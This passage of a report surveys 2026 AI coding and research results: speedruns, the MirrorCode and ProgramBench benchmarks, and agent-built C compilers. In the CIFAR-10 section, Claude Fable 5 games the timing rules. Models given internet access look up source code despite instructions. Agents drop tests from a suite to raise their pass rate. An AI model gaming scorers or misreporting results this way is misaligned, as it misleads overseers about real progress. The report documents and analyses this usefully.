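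In a later experiment, 18 models started from 3,290 steps with no internet access, when the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in under nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and the better ones ran more careful experiments, for instance by re-testing a discarded idea after the rest of the recipe had changed. Prime Intellect started several runs for most models and extended the promising ones, so 81.7% is a best-run figure, and a typical run would score lower.

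METR uses a constrained version of the speedrun, Budget NanoGPT, to test models before release. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above Fable 5.1" on verifiable tasks, mainly because it performed strongly on Budget NanoGPT and because of information that Anthropic supplied. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers METR's wider tests, which also point to fast progress.

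### Fable 5 and the CIFAR-10 record

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In mid-2026, the speed record for training a network on a single chip to sort them with 94% accuracy was 1.98 seconds. Hiverge, a company whose agent had also earned one of the four AI credits on NanoGPT, held the record, so it was probably not purely human work. The best earlier solution, by the researcher Keller Jordan, took 2.59 seconds.

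Researchers gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each at improving the Hiverge solution, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve it. When moved back to Jordan's solution, those two models mostly shortened the training schedule and tuned settings. Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds, a gain of 7.6%.

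Most of that gain came from progressive resizing. Training starts on images shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, moves up to 28 by 28 and finishes at full size, so the early steps take much less compute. The technique is standard in speed contests on ImageNet, a larger image collection, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 records. In METR's terms it would count as imported or adapted. Four of Fable 5's five runs used some form of it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 considered the idea but never tried it, and Opus 4.8 dropped it in one run after wrongly concluding that Jordan's code already did something similar.

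Fable 5 also bent the rules more often and more cleverly than the other two. It prepared all the randomly altered training images before the clock started, although the existing record counts that work in its time. It resubmitted near-identical programs to try to get a faster machine. In its best run, it added a 60-second pause before the timed part so the chip would cool down and run slightly faster, which saved about 9 milliseconds. The automatic scorer credited Fable 5 with a 22% improvement, which fell to 7.6% after people reviewed the solution and re-ran it 200 times.

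Much of this happened after the model had reported that it was finished and the harness had prompted it to keep improving. In its running notes, the model used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and the low-level code, which suggests that it could distinguish the two kinds of gain.

### From contests to engineering

In all these cases, someone else had already decided what the program should do. AtCoder's staff chose the problem, wrote the statement and built the scorer, which is much of what Brooks considered the hard part of software. Dębiak describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as very heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. Large codebases are closer to the reverse, because many of their parts are simple on their own but difficult to change together. The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI can beat the best specialists on a short, hard problem, but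 they hardly bear on whether it can keep a million lines of code consistent.

Instant scoring matters at least as much. ALE-Agent's thousands of model calls helped because a contest program gets a score as soon as it runs. They would help much less if each trial needed a week of use by customers. The CIFAR-10 runs are also a warning about long tasks. Most of their apparent gain came from gaming, even though they were measured with a stopwatch and an accuracy threshold. The researchers who ran them expect airtight rules to be very hard to write for something as complex as training a leading language model.

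Nobody maintains a contest program after the contest. NanoGPT is a partial exception, since each contributor has to build on the previous record. METR asked the project's maintainer to review what its AI agents had produced. He would have merged roughly 70% of the ideas, but those accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some changes as brittle, such as stopping training the first time the loss touched the target. He called much of the rest "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data, a kind of improvement people often contribute.

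Some engineering work resembles a contest. Companies pay specialists to schedule factories and plan deliveries, and Nochide does this kind of optimisation for a living. Making a slow program faster is similar, provided that a test suite guards its behaviour. The contest results probably carry over fairly directly to such tasks. The effect on a whole job depends on how much of its time goes to them. That share grows if people can build scorers for work that doesn't come with one. The easiest source of a scorer is an existing program, because its behaviour shows what a copy should do.

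## Rebuilding whole programs without their source code

Two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models) give an agent a working program, called the reference program, that it can run but not read. The agent has to write a new program, which is scored on whether it behaves the same way. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard published ProgramBench in May 2026, and all nine models they tested scored zero. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 56% on the other benchmark, MirrorCode, a month later.

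### How a MirrorCode task works

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, developed MirrorCode with METR to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own. MirrorCode's 25 target programs include Unix utilities, tools for storing and querying data, bioinformatics software, interpreters, cryptography and compression tools, and programs that look for faults in code without running it. All are command-line programs, where the user types a command and reads the text that comes back.

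An agent starts with the program, its documentation and some example test inputs. It can run the program with any options and see the output, but it can't see the source code. It has no internet access, so it can't look the code up or download other people's libraries. Epoch AI points out that the agent therefore has to design the structure of the entire program, which it would not need to do if it were translating the original piece by piece.

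The agent tries commands on the original program and writes code to match its behavior. At any time it can score its code against the visible tests without ending the session. When the record of its work becomes too long for the model to read at once, the harness condenses it and the agent continues.

A scorer runs the finished program on each test input and checks that everything it prints, including error messages, is identical to the original's output. Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, which come from the original program's test suites, real-world data and language models. On average, 34% of the tests are held out, meaning the agent never sees them while it works. Without held-out tests, an agent could pass by storing the right answer to every test in a table. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test.

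An agent might also submit a thin wrapper that just calls the original program, so Epoch AI's scorer runs the new code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. Epoch AI then told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded. The precaution seems sensible, given how inventively Fable 5 bent the rules in the CIFAR-10 runs.

The programs vary widely in size, though line counts can mislead. The newsletter *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) lists the tree-handling program gotree at 16,000 lines, Apple's configuration language pkl at 61,000 and qsv_select at 87,000. But qsv_select only picks out and reorders columns in a data table, which should take far fewer lines, so its figure probably covers a larger program that it belongs to.

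### The paper and the leaderboard

Epoch AI has run MirrorCode under two sets of rules, and scores from the two are not comparable. For the paper that introduced the benchmark, agents attempted all 25 programs, which Epoch AI sorts into small, medium and large. They wrote the small and medium ones in six programming languages. Attempts had no time limit, and those on small and medium programs had a budget of one billion tokens each.

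The public leaderboard leaves out the ten small programs. Agents write each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which is much rarer in models' training data. They attempt each of these 30 tasks three times, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

When MirrorCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. These figures seem to include the ten small programs, which every tested model rebuilt reliably and which the leaderboard leaves out. A model that solved those ten and four of the other 15 would score 56% on the full set but only 27% on the leaderboard. A newer model with 40% on the leaderboard might therefore be much better than one that scored 56% at launch.

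According to the paper's tally, which Clark quotes, at least one attempt passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs. For four more, the best attempt passed over 99% of the tests, and for the last four, no attempt did. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and on mailauth, which authenticates email. This tally is more generous than the 56%, because a single perfect run by any model counts a program as solved. The average is more relevant to someone who needs one program rebuilt once.

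Sources disagree on whether any model has rebuilt one of the largest programs. The Decoder reports that none has, but Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented pkl. Both could be true if pkl is one of the near misses. Epoch AI also calls gotree a success, although no copy of it passed every test.

MirrorCode estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The trend in cost is less clear. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost about a third as much as Opus 4.1. The launch scores are now half a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

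### The gotree example

Biologists use gotree to process phylogenetic trees, the branching diagrams that show how species are related. The program has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The test they failed covers a rare case in a little-used command for changing date annotations. Gotree remains unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, but Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect. That seems fair, since few clients would reject an engineer's work over one obscure fault. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also rebuilt gotree in several other languages, at $100 to $400 per rebuild.

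If an engineer works a 40-hour week and costs $100 an hour, two weeks come to 80 hours and $8,000, which is 32 times the model's bill. Seventeen weeks come to 680 hours and $68,000, or 271 times the bill. The engineer would need 6 to 49 times as many working hours as the model. The top of each range is 8.5 times the bottom because the estimate of the engineer's time, which nobody measured, runs from two to 17 weeks.

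Now suppose that an engineer also spends 20 hours checking the copy before anyone relies on it. The total rises from $251 to $2,251, and the advantage shrinks to between 3.6 and 30 times:

| Cost on the AI side | If an engineer needs 2 weeks | If an engineer needs 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $251, the bill for the 14-hour run | 32 times cheaper | 271 times cheaper |
| $400, the most that a gotree rebuild cost | 20 times cheaper | 170 times cheaper |
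| $251 plus 20 hours of checking | 3.6 times cheaper | 30 times cheaper |

An engineer would have to rebuild gotree in two and a half hours to match the $251, so the model would still be cheaper with almost any error in the estimate. Such an error would change the size of the saving, which depends as much on how long people spend checking as on how fast the model works.

In the longest run that Epoch AI describes, an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help. The run cost $2,600, which would pay for 26 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. It probably didn't produce a perfect copy, if The Decoder is right that no model solved a large program. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would now stop such a run early.

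### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 programs from public code repositories. They range from 212 to 2.7 million lines, with a median of about 8,600, and include the SQLite database, the FFmpeg video and audio software, and the interpreter for PHP, a language common on websites. As in MirrorCode, the agent can run the program and read its documentation but has no source code or internet access. It may write the copy in any language.

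An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests. It could see the original source code, so it could collect the project's own tests and add more to cover as much of the code as possible. Yang and colleagues threw out any test that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. The agents that rebuild the programs never see them.

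None of the nine models passed every test for any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The same programs tended to be hard for all the models, which scored well on small utilities but poorly on FFmpeg and PHP.

The score of zero lasted less than a week. GPT-5.5, which was not among the nine models, completed a task at two of its higher reasoning-effort settings (Lieret, 2026, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*). It wrote the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other.

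Anthropic's safeguards pass certain requests for Fable 5 to another model, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on 100% of ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score under Fable 5's name may therefore be weak evidence of Fable 5's own ability.

### Why the same model scored 56% and zero

The size of the programs can't explain the gap, because ProgramBench includes programs far smaller than gotree and no model completed even those. The pass mark can't either, since both benchmarks require every test to pass. Budget and feedback are the larger differences:

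| | MirrorCode, as in its paper | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Language of the copy | the task sets it | the agent chooses |
| Tests the agent can see | about two-thirds | none |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens (except on large programs), no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Opus 4.7's score at launch | 56% | 0% |

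In 98.1% of ProgramBench runs, the agent submitted its program before reaching the time or spending limit, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back. With GPT-5.4, the agent called the model only 16 times per task on average and usually wrote nearly all of its code in a single step.

The agents stopped because they had no signal that their programs were still wrong. A MirrorCode agent can run the visible tests, see that some fail, and keep working, whereas a ProgramBench agent has to invent its own tests and guess when it has tried enough. So a bigger budget would probably have helped only if the agents had also had a reason to use it. Showing ProgramBench's agents two-thirds of its tests would check this explanation directly. Reasoning effort may also matter, since GPT-5.5 solved its first task on settings above the defaults Yang and colleagues used.

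Hidden tests also make a perfect score much harder to reach. If a copy has a 99% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 770 is 0.99^770, or about 1 in 2,300. If the chance per test is 99.9%, the chance of passing all 770 rises to 46%. Real tests are not independent, because one bug can cause dozens to fail, but a copy that is almost entirely right can still count as a failure. When an agent can see most of the tests, it can fix the failures one by one, and many of those repairs will make held-out tests pass too.

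Faulty tests would also keep scores at zero. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. Vetto, however, says it found problems in the released tasks. It says its set of 50 replacement tasks, *ProgramBench Vetted*, adds controls against duplicate tests, poor working environments, unfair tests and exploitable scoring. Vetto is promoting a rival product, so it has an interest in finding flaws. Still, even rare mistakes matter with this pass mark, because one unfair test is enough to make a task impossible to solve.

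### No engineer has taken the test

Neither benchmark has a measured human baseline, so MirrorCode's comparison with engineers depends on its authors' judgement. By the arithmetic above, paying one engineer to rebuild gotree once would cost $8,000 to $68,000, and a fair baseline would need several engineers and many programs.

The same gap makes ProgramBench's zero hard to interpret. An engineer with six hours, no AI and no visible tests would almost certainly fail to rebuild PHP, though they might well succeed on a 212-line program. The zero is therefore not clear evidence that engineers are still well ahead. Timing a few engineers on the smallest programs would be inexpensive and would show whether the zero reflects the models or the test.

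### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of a test's answers or source material in a model's training data. Both benchmarks use open-source programs, so the models have probably read many of the originals. Blocking internet access stops models from looking up the source code, but it doesn't remove what they remember from training. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged three of them on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code.

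Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation was not the main explanation for the results, though it can't rule out that memorisation helped.

Memorisation is hard to detect because a model can reproduce the logic of code it has seen without reproducing the text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of memorisation, which text-matching checks miss. Rebuilding gotree in several languages rules out plain copying but not translation from memory.

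ProgramBench partly tests whether models rely on remembered code. Yang and colleagues made the models write each copy in a different language from the original, which should hurt models that do. The scores of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 fell noticeably, those of all three GPT models rose, and the rest barely changed. Memory may therefore have helped the two Opus models. But writing in another language could also lower their scores for other reasons, and the rise for the GPT models suggests that they don't always pick the language that suits them best.

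Vetto argues that a model may have seen a program and still be unable to rebuild it from its behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". The analogy is loose, but the point is reasonable.

Employers care most about whether the skill carries over to private code that no model has read. Epoch AI expects that it would, which is plausible because the models also rebuilt programs they showed no signs of having memorised. The cleanest test would use unpublished programs and engineers who have never seen them.

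### A reference program is a complete specification

In both benchmarks, running the original program settles any question about what the copy should do. Yang and colleagues compare this to asking a product manager what a certain option should do, but no real product manager answers thousands of such questions instantly and without contradiction. In Weber's grading application, by contrast, the students' report met its specification but was still wrong, and nobody knew until people used it.

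*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) had agents build whole codebases from a written description, without a reference program. Even the strongest passed fewer than 40% of the tests on average. Agents stopped too early, lost track of the overall design or broke the links between files. MirrorCode's agents, which had a reference program, typically passed at least 90% of the tests even on tasks they failed. The difference fits the idea that a reference program removes much of the difficulty, but the comparison is rough because *NL2Repo-Bench* used older models and its tasks differed in other ways.

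A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that MirrorCode's programs are mostly collections of standard, separate functions, the kind of work language models do best. That describes gotree quite well, since an agent can write its 40 commands more or less one at a time. It fits pkl less well, because the parts of a programming language have to work together. A participant in the discussion of the Alignment Forum post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly expects less impressive results on very long tasks that would be hard to hand to a huge team of people who each know little about the whole.

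Clark, by contrast, is struck that an agent can work out how an unfamiliar program behaves just by using it. In ProgramBench, four representative models used between 23% and 34% of their actions to probe the original program.

Some real projects have something close to a reference program, such as replacing an old system, moving a program to a new language, or writing software that must be compatible with an existing product. Writing a compiler for an established language, as sixteen Claude agents did for C, is another example. The MirrorCode results are fairly direct evidence of what agents can do on such projects.

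Matching output doesn't show how good the underlying code is, however. Yang and colleagues compared the originals with the copies that passed at least 75% of their tests. The median copy had 1,173 lines against 3,068 in the original, 3 files against 15, and far fewer but longer functions. Some copies are shorter because they do less, since many failed up to a quarter of the tests. But engineers taking over a program packed into one or two files would have a harder time dividing up the work and changing one part without breaking another. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use either, so a copy could pass every test and still be too slow to replace the original.

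## A C compiler written by sixteen agents

Claude's C Compiler passes nearly all of its tests, but the programs it compiles run too slowly for it to be a practical replacement for an established compiler. Sixteen agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks, at an API cost of just under $20,000. The compiler, announced in February 2026, is about 100,000 lines of Rust and can build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiment, describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

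### From C to a running program

Turning C code into a program takes four steps. A preprocessor pulls in shared files and expands abbreviations. The compiler itself translates the result into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. An assembler encodes those instructions as numbers, and a linker joins the encoded files into one program.

The second step has several stages. The compiler splits the text into names, numbers and symbols, builds a tree that shows how they fit together, and converts the tree into an intermediate representation, a simplified form not tied to any one processor. Optimisation passes rewrite this form so that the program does the same thing in fewer steps. Finally, the compiler picks instructions for a particular processor and decides which values to keep in registers, the processor's few, very fast storage slots.

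The worst fault in a compiler is a miscompilation, where the compiler reports no error but the program it produces does the wrong thing. Such faults are easy to make when compiling C. John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools for testing compilers, quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks writing code to read C and was still fixing bugs a year later. Linux is even harder to compile because its developers rely on features that GCC, the free compiler they normally use, adds to the language.

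### How the agents shared the work

A coding agent normally stops after part of a long job and waits for a person to reply. Carlini put each agent in a loop that started a new session as soon as the last one ended. Every session had the same instructions: break the problem into small pieces, keep track of them, decide what to do next and carry on until the compiler is perfect. The loops were set to run indefinitely, but one agent accidentally ended its own by killing the process that ran it.

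Each session ran in a fresh container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. The agents shared a code repository managed with Git, a tool that records every change. Each agent copied the repository into its container, worked on the copy and sent its changes back.

Lock files kept two agents from doing the same task. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a folder called current_tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the slower one's claim because its copy was out of date. That agent then had to fetch the other's file, saw that the task was taken and chose something else. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent back the result and deleted its lock file.

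No agent directed the others. Each usually picked the next most obvious problem, and the agents could communicate only through the repository. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the design and their progress. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at an average cost of about $10 per session.

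### Tests as the only supervisor

Carlini concluded that the tests for an unattended agent have to be nearly perfect, because the agent works to pass them and will otherwise solve the wrong problem. He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and designed a new test when he noticed the agents making a new kind of mistake.

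Carlini also had to design the test output for a language model. The tests printed only a few lines, because long output uses up the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, and they put each error on one line with the word ERROR so that a search would find it. Claude can't tell how much time is passing and would run tests for hours, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got its own sample, which stayed the same between runs so that the agent could spot regressions.

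A large test suite also makes it easy to divide the work, since each agent can take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the suite, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile.

### Using GCC to find faults in the kernel

This arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is one huge task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, making no more progress than a single agent would have.

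Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of that share with GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. Different agents had different shares, so they found and fixed different bugs.

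harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test, counted 2,844 C files in a standard x86 kernel. If one file is at fault and each attempt rules out half of the candidates, 12 attempts are enough to find it. But some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together. There are about four million possible pairs, far too many to try, so Carlini used delta debugging, which repeatedly drops parts of a failing set and keeps only what the failure needs.

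The technique requires a trustworthy compiler for the same language, which people writing the first compiler for a new language don't have. GCC was what MirrorCode and ProgramBench would call the reference program, and here it could replace any part of the new program as well as supply correct answers.

### What the compiler can and can't do

Carlini reports a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture tests, which are meant to strain a compiler. The compiler also builds the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg, the machine emulator QEMU and the game Doom. He had given earlier models the same task. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

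The compiler still needed GCC to build Linux for x86. An x86 machine starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes of code for this phase. Claude's compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that code instead. The agents had begun writing their own assembler and linker, but these were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration.

That probably explains why the independent test could not reproduce the kernel build. Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 files without an error, but linking them failed with 40,784 undefined references, which harshanu.space traced to faulty entries in the compiled files. The tester had used GCC for the 16-bit code and for files already in assembly language, but apparently left the rest to Claude's assembler. On that week's evidence, Claude's compiler could compile the kernel's C code but needed GCC's help to produce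 a bootable x86 system.

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler could not compile the "hello world" example from its own instructions on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, because it looked for some standard files in the wrong place.

Carlini writes that the compiler's output, even with all optimisations on, is less efficient than GCC's with all of them off. Outside measurements mostly agree, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the program. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran found that a small simulation ran 12% faster than with unoptimised GCC, but 2.76 times slower than with GCC's usual optimisation. In a test on harshanu.space, a function with 32 variables ran 4.2 times slower than with unoptimised GCC, because Claude's compiler keeps moving values between registers and much slower memory. The hardware site Chips and Cheese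 ran eight standard benchmark programs for *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' piece with real measurements. Performance was on average more than 70% lower than with GCC, so the programs took over three times as long.

The most quoted figure is that SQLite ran 737 times slower when compiled with the agents' compiler than with unoptimised GCC. One of the 42 database operations in harshanu.space's test took 7,432 of the 7,518 seconds. The other 41 together took about nine times as long as with GCC. The site attributes the slow query to a loop of about a billion steps, but the GCC version finished the same query in 0.047 seconds, too little time for a billion steps. So the two versions probably searched the data in different ways, which would point to a mistake in the code the agents' compiler produced, even though its answers were correct.

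### Where the agents got stuck

Towards the end of the two weeks, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added automatic checks that kept a change out of the shared code if it broke something that worked. The checks helped, but he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. He tried hard to remove several of the remaining limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and bug fixes still frequently broke old ones. He couldn't get a 16-bit code generator, for example.

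### The human part

Agents wrote all the code, and nobody sat with them to debug it or comment on its quality, as Anthropic's public project page, *Claude's C Compiler*, says in its only human-written paragraph. The phrase "Zero Human Input" in the headline of Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* (2026) is still wrong. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) is closer with "minimal supervision".

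But Carlini chose the task and required the compiler to have no outside dependencies, be compatible with GCC, support several processors and be able to build Linux. He also specified the type of intermediate representation. He built the loop, the locks and the tests, noticed when the agents were stuck on the kernel, and worked out how to split up that work. He gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, speeding up the compiler, writing documentation, or criticising the design as an experienced Rust programmer would. He left the rest of the design and all of the coding to Claude. The agents did the writing and a person did much of the specifying and testing, which is close to the division that Brooks drew. People had also written the test suites and GCC itself, over decades.

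The amount of labour the project saved is therefore uncertain. Carlini estimates that $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, but he gives no figure for his own hours. At $100 an hour, $20,000 buys 200 hours, or five weeks of one engineer's time. Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't write a compiler this capable in six months, so the project probably did save labour for anyone who wanted such a compiler. But GCC is free and better, so this is close to what METR calls a Cadillac task.

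Some enthusiasts compared the two weeks with the 37 years people have spent on GCC. Steven Sinofsky, quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, replied that GCC fully worked in 1987 for the language as it was then, and that developers spent the later years keeping up with new language features, processors and optimisation methods.

### What compiler engineers made of it

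Chris Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, calls the project a milestone for the industry. Lattner, who built GCC's main rival, Clang, is struck that the agents not only wrote good functions but kept the architecture coherent across many connected parts. He compares the result to a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and finds nothing new in it. He also thinks some design choices were aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, and predicts that the compiler will do badly on code outside its test suite.

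Regehr tested something close to that prediction two weeks later. His group's tools, Csmith and YARPGen, generate random C programs. Csmith checks a compiler by comparing its output with another compiler's, while YARPGen works out the right answer in advance. Someone else had already posted a test in which Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop, shrank each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex agent to fix the compiler bug it exposed.

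After 11 fixes, the compiler handled about 200,000 YARPGen programs overnight without a miscompilation, and then about 200,000 from Csmith. Zero failures in 200,000 random tests suggests a failure rate below about 1 in 67,000 for programs of that type. Regehr stresses that the compiler could instead have been so specialised to its original tests that nobody could repair it. Lattner was right that it failed on unfamiliar code, but the problems were shallower than he feared, at least for the part of C that the two tools generate. Regehr didn't check whether the fixes were good code.

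Compilers written by experts also produce wrong code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which introduced Csmith, reported that every compiler tested did so for some valid program. But the bugs in mature compilers are mostly in their elaborate optimisers, whereas Claude's compiler got basic rules wrong. One failing program divided 3,357,492,005 by 3. That number fits in 32 bits only if the compiler treats it as unsigned, meaning never negative, and several of the 11 bugs came from confusing signed and unsigned values. Regehr judged that for people who work on production compilers, Claude's compiler "isn't even a useful prototype".

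Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by an engineer who has written several industrial compilers, found the source surprisingly well organised and the handling of C's rarer features good. It also found that the compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. The article suggests this is because published C code nearly always compiles, so a model sees few examples of errors to catch. One optimisation in the source had no effect on the machine code in a few tests. A test suite that checks only whether programs give the right answer would miss both faults.

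### The training-data objection

Many open-source C compilers exist, and Claude was almost certainly trained on them. On Hacker News, an engineer who had spent years getting Clang to build Linux admired the result, and someone replied that his work was in the training set too. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but the term normally means that the programmers have never seen the original, a stricter condition that Claude can't meet.

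Defenders point out that Claude's compiler is written in Rust while GCC and Clang are not, though Regehr notes that current models are very good at carrying ideas from one language to another. Shape of Code searched for copies of some of the compiler's comments and found none. But Lattner says Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and of LLVM, the system underlying Clang, and he mentions reports that some standard files closely resemble existing ones. He still finds the criticism "ridiculous", since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. He treats copyright as a separate and unsettled question.

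The objection limits what the project shows about unfamiliar work, such as a compiler for a company's own new language. It doesn't make the project trivial, because Opus 4.5 presumably had much the same compilers in its training data and still failed on large programs.

### Use since, and repeats by other models

Hardly anyone seems to have used the compiler. By April 2026 the project's page gave the compiler's own assembler and linker as the default and listed over 150 more programs it could build, but the project had published no releases. A human-written paragraph on the page recommends against using the code and warns that the documentation, which Claude wrote, may be false. Regehr published his repaired copy for others to continue testing. Another programmer adapted the compiler as *rust-gcc*, part of a personal attempt to build software packages without GCC.

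Others have since repeated parts of the task. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, had agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, write a C compiler in Rust. Manager agents split up the work and reviewed each change before it entered the shared code. The run took 123 hours and cost $44.38, about 1/450 of what Carlini's cost. The compiler at first handled 61 of 100 Csmith programs correctly, and 93 after repairs. The other seven timed out, as they also did under Clang. A later version still passed all 93, so the repairs did not undo one another, at least on this small fixed set.

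The low cost is impressive, but the two projects are not equivalent. The newer compiler targets only x86 processors, and the largest real program in its main test suites was SQLite, which is far smaller than Linux. In a follow-up, agents continued another compiler that a different model had begun, and passed all 1,820 tests in one suite. However, they had removed 50 of the suite's original 1,870 tests for documented reasons, such as unsupported features, so the pass rate depended partly on which tests the agents chose to keep.

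Monperrus (2026), in *TinyMonOS*, aimed for independence from human-written tools instead of size. One agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a small operating system and a compiler, assembler and linker to build it. GCC compiled these tools once, and they then repeatedly recompiled themselves until two successive generations were identical byte for byte. This match shows that the tools no longer depend on GCC's output, but not that they are correct, so the agent also booted the whole operating system and compared what it printed with the expected text.

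Of 113 defects in the system, 91 were in the tools that build it, and 45 of the 113 produced no error message. The compiler handles only the parts of C that the project needed. Monperrus wrote no code, and half of his 28 prompts were three words or fewer, such as "proceed".

| Project | Model | Code | Agents' time and cost | Largest program compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100,000 lines | two weeks, $20,000 | Linux 6.9, with some help from GCC |
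| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 219,676 lines, including comments | 123 hours, $44 | SQLite |
| Monperrus | Claude Sonnet 5 | 6,430 lines for compiler, assembler and linker | 6.2 hours, cost not given | its own small operating system |

*Antigravity's C Compiler*, a hobbyist project written with Google's Antigravity agents, supports four processor types and agrees with established compilers on at least 98% of 364 tests, but it can't yet compile SQLite. None of these projects attempted Linux, and no later Claude model seems to have a published result on Carlini's full task. Writing a C compiler in Rust is now one of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of whole software projects (AI Engineer, 2026). *SWE-Marathon* (2026) uses performance thresholds and checks for cheating alongside ordinary tests, so a compiler as slow as Claude's might pass the tests and still fail the task.

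## A web browser written by hundreds of agents

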